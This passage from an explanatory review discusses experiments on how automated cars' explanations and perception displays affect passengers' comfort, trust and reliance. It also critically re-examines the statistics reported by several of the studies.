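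A wrong reason reduced comfort less in risky scenes than in safe ones, perhaps because comfort was already low in the risky scenes. But this difference did not appear when the action was also wrong, which makes the result hard to interpret.

Some wrong announcements would have been dangerous if the car had acted on them. For example, the car might announce a left turn while going straight on, when turning left would cause a crash. Such mistakes lowered satisfaction and confidence by almost half a point more than harmless ones. The researchers conclude that people also felt less comfortable, but that difference was not significant (p = 0.07). There was no detectable effect on the choice to rely on the car.

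People who already trusted automated cars more gave higher ratings for comfort (r = 0.52) and confidence (r = 0.51), and were somewhat more willing to rely on the car (r = 0.30). People who considered themselves knowledgeable about automated cars also gave higher ratings, and they tended to be more trusting beforehand too. These correlations use each person's average over all three versions, so they don't show whether trusting people were more forgiving of mistakes.

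Two-thirds of the videos contained a wrong explanation, yet participants' general trust in automated cars did not change significantly over the session. But they felt they understood such cars' decisions less well than before.

### Is it reasonable to trust the driving less?

The car drove well in every video. Judged by that driving alone, the wrong explanations caused under-reliance, because they made participants more likely to prefer taking over. But a passenger also has to think about the next junction, and a car that mistakes a pedestrian for a cyclist may misjudge how fast the person will move.

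How much a mistake should worry a passenger depends on where it came from. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a car has poor perception. Suppose also that a car with poor perception gives a wrong explanation half the time, and a car with good perception one time in 20. After one wrong explanation, the chance that the car has poor perception becomes

**0.10 × 0.50 / (0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 0.53**

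The passenger has also seen the car brake safely, but this is weak evidence of good perception if cars with poor perception usually brake safely too. If cars with poor perception handle 90 per cent of such scenes correctly and other cars handle 99 per cent, seeing one safe manoeuvre lowers the probability that this car has poor perception only from 53 to about 50 per cent.

If instead a separate program writes the explanations and makes mistakes equally often whatever the car perceives, a wrong explanation is no evidence about the driving, and the chance of poor perception stays at 10 per cent. Participants could not tell which kind of car they were watching, so their loss of confidence was not obviously a mistake.

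Kaufman and colleagues suggest that cars could have separate indicators for the explanation system and the driving system, to reassure passengers that the car can still drive when its explanation is wrong. They add that this could mislead people if the two systems are connected.

### Vague words that hide mistakes

A designer could also avoid visible mistakes by making explanations less precise. If an automated car misidentifies another car as a van, "van ahead" is false but "vehicle ahead" is still true. More precise explanations can be wrong in more ways, so they reveal perception errors that vague ones hide.

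Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025), in *A transparency paradox?*, tested whether passengers are better off without detailed explanations. Developers and remote operators can use such explanations to find faults, but passengers may worry about faults that don't affect the driving. The researchers expected people to feel safer with vague explanations, partly because of the evidence that reasons can reassure people even when they contain no information.

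At the University of Oxford, 39 people aged 18 to 59 wore a virtual-reality headset and took three rides in a simulated Level 4 car. On one ride, the car gave vague spoken explanations, calling pedestrians "road users", traffic lights "traffic signs" and everything else that moved "vehicles". On the other two, its explanations were specific, but 1 of 22 was wrong on one ride and 12 of 24 were wrong on the other. The car obeyed the rules and avoided collisions on every ride.

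The researchers did not set an error rate for the vague ride. They chose words that hid every case in which the car mistook one kind of object for another, so the car would have sounded the same at any error rate.

| Measure | Type | Vague | Specific, 5% wrong | Specific, 50% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived safety, out of 7 | Rating | 4.89 | 4.93 | 3.86 |
| Anxiety, out of 7 | Rating | 2.81 | 2.79 | 3.93 |
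| Wish to take over, out of 7 | Rating | 2.79 | 3.31 | 3.87 |
| Button presses per ride | Behaviour that reports a feeling | 2.3 | 1.6 | 4.9 |

Vague explanations did not make people feel safer than specific ones that were nearly always right. People felt less safe and more anxious when half the specific explanations were wrong than when 5 per cent were wrong. Even when half were wrong, average anxiety was only around the middle of the scale.

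The abstract of the preprint, *A Transparency Paradox?* (2024), linked vague explanations to lower feelings of safety. The published article is more cautious. The averages are the same in both versions, and the vague ride scored only 0.04 points below the ride with few errors. The published article still describes passengers as preferring specific explanations when errors are rare, and their comments offer some support for this. Ten people called the explanations plausible on the ride with few errors, compared with two on the vague ride, where six found them unintelligible.

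### Wanting to take over

Passengers wanted to take over least on the ride with vague explanations and most on the ride with many errors. Omeiza and colleagues report that this difference was significant (corrected p = 0.017). Recalculating from their published ranks suggests that 0.017 is the uncorrected value, and that correcting for multiple comparisons raises it to about 0.05.

The researchers found no significant difference between the two specific rides, and suggest that people who learn of more errors may not want more control. The evidence is too weak for that conclusion. The average rose from 3.31 to 3.87, and seven people mentioned wanting to take over after the ride with many errors, compared with two after each of the others.

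The passengers could not take over, but they could press a button when an explanation or a decision made them feel confused, anxious or unsafe. They pressed it about three times as often on the ride with many errors as on the ride with few. Pressing the button is behaviour, but it is closer to answering a question than to refusing to rely on the car. Someone who presses it because "cyclist" is obviously the wrong word may still be happy to stay in the passenger seat.

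Each version also had its own route through the same virtual town, so differences in traffic could have affected the results. The vague ride was the longest, at five and a half minutes. Per minute, people pressed the button about 0.4 times on both the vague ride and the ride with few errors, and 1.1 times on the ride with many errors.

Whether the passengers' doubts were justified depends on which mistakes the car made. Confusing a car with a van rarely matters. But on the ride with many errors, the automated car moved off at a green light and explained that the light was switched off. A car that cannot tell a working light from a broken one might misjudge who has priority at the next junction. One passenger sensibly wanted more control at traffic lights in particular, and felt better able than the car to tell whether a light was working. The researchers report only overall effects, so we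 can't tell whether passengers generally worried more about the serious mistakes.

The vague explanations would have prevented this response. With them, a car that misread half of what it detected could seem about as safe as one that was nearly always right. Hiding the faults this way spares passengers needless worry if the faults never affect the driving, but it also removes a warning if they sometimes do.

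### Where passengers looked

The researchers tracked passengers' gaze and compared it with that of one of the researchers, who knew the routes and had watched the lane ahead and the road users mentioned in the explanations. In the article's results table, passengers' gaze was closest to the researcher's on the ride with many errors (an average distance of 3.2, compared with 4.4 on the vague ride and 7.7 on the ride with few errors). In the discussion section, however, the researchers write that passengers looked further from the researcher's points on that ride.

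If the table is right, frequent mistakes may have led passengers to watch the road more closely, though the different routes could also have caused the difference. One passenger wanted to look at the buildings but felt obliged to check that the car was making the right decisions. Passengers' gaze was not related to their anxiety. Closer watching would be useful in a car that might need help, but a Level 4 car is supposed to spare its passengers this effort.

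### Choosing how much autonomy to give the car

Another way to measure reliance is to ask people how much of the driving they would leave to the car. Tanevska, Winkle and Castellano (2025), in *Information vs situation*, did this online with 206 licensed drivers, whose average age was 36. Participants looked at computer-generated pictures and read a story about being in an automated car. Half saw a simple display with a map and the car's speed. The other half saw everything the car was processing and the action it recommended.

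In the motorway story, another car cut in dangerously and the automated car made an emergency stop. In the suburban story, the car slowed to 20 km/h on an empty street for no visible reason, and then a school came into view from behind some trees. Each story had three scenes, and after each scene participants chose what they would do. The researchers converted the answers into SAE levels: 0 for taking over, 1 for putting hands back on the wheel, 2 for watching the road, and 3 for letting the car continue or checking a phone.

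The fuller display raised trust and comfort slightly in some scenes. It raised the chosen level of autonomy in only one of the six scenes, when the car slowed down on the empty street (p = 0.004). In random pairs of one person from each group, the person with the fuller display would have chosen the higher level 21 percentage points more often than the lower one. The result would remain significant after correcting for the six scenes tested.

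That was also the scene where a correct action looked most like a mistake. On the motorway, anyone could see the car cutting in, so passengers needed little explanation from the display. Similarly, at the T-junction in Thill and colleagues' simulator, giving drivers a reason helped them accept a good route that conflicted with the road signs.

The situation mattered far more than the display. People gave the car much less autonomy on the motorway than in the suburb, whatever the screen showed. Their trust was fairly consistent between the two stories (a correlation of 0.62), but the level of autonomy they chose was less so (0.34), perhaps because people can trust a car and still want to hold the wheel at high speed.

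The car acted correctly in both stories, so the extra autonomy on the suburban street was justified. But people were imagining what they would do from still pictures, and their choices had no real consequences. The scale also mixes reliance with attentiveness. People could select several answers, which the researchers averaged. Someone who let the car continue and watched the road scored 2.5, and someone who let it continue and checked a phone scored 3, although both left the car in control.

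More information may not always raise trust in dangerous situations. On the motorway, people with the fuller display reported more trust after the other car cut in. But Tanevska and colleagues also describe a 2020 experiment by Ha and colleagues that found the opposite. When people thought a situation was very risky, they trusted the car most if it gave no explanation and least if it gave the cause of its action. The order was reversed in situations that seemed less risky.

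### Showing what the car perceives

A car can display what its sensors detect instead of describing its surroundings in words. In *From Black Box to Transparency*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used a simulator at Nanjing University of Science and Technology to test whether such a display changed how often people braked. The 29 participants, whose average age was 26, each took three drives of up to three minutes through a city in a self-driving car. On each drive, the vehicle ahead slowed suddenly and a pedestrian stepped out.

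On one drive, people saw only the road. On another, a standard display showed speed and navigation. On the third, an enhanced display also drew the car's intended path on the windscreen, and a side screen showed camera views, laser measurements of the surroundings and a picture in which the software had labelled each type of object.

Pressing the brake is actual behaviour, and it is the best measure of reliance in any of these passenger experiments. More than half the participants never braked. The proportion who braked at least once was about 38 per cent both with no display and with the standard one, and 28 per cent with the enhanced one. The researchers write that the proportion "dropped significantly", but the difference is three people (11 against 8), and their own tests showed no significant effect on how often people braked (p = 0.35), how long they braked or how hard.

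The paper describes no driving errors by the car, so braking was probably unnecessary and less of it would have been an improvement. With so few people and such short drives, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

The evidence on trust is weaker still. The questionnaire asked whether the system was useful and easy to use, not whether people expected it to drive safely. Li, Zhou and colleagues say the enhanced display made the system seem 28.5 per cent more useful. But the averages in their results section are 3.1 with no display, 4.3 with the standard display and 3.6 with the enhanced one. The standard display scored highest, and no comparison between these averages gives 28.5 per cent.

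The eye-tracking results are also inconsistent. People spent less time looking steadily at things when they had the enhanced display than when they had the standard one, which the researchers take as a sign of lower mental effort. Pupils widen with effort, but the article reports the widest average pupils with the standard display in one place and without any display in another. According to the results section, people also rated the enhanced display as taking more effort to understand than the standard one, although the overall test for that question was not significant.

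A display that labels objects should reveal mistakes in perception much as specific spoken explanations do, because a pedestrian the car misses will have no label. Omeiza and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Jansen and colleagues in which people became sceptical of automated cars after seeing how well the software detected and predicted events in difficult scenes. The Nanjing researchers did not add perception mistakes to their display, so their experiment cannot show whether people would notice an unlabelled pedestrian in time to brake.
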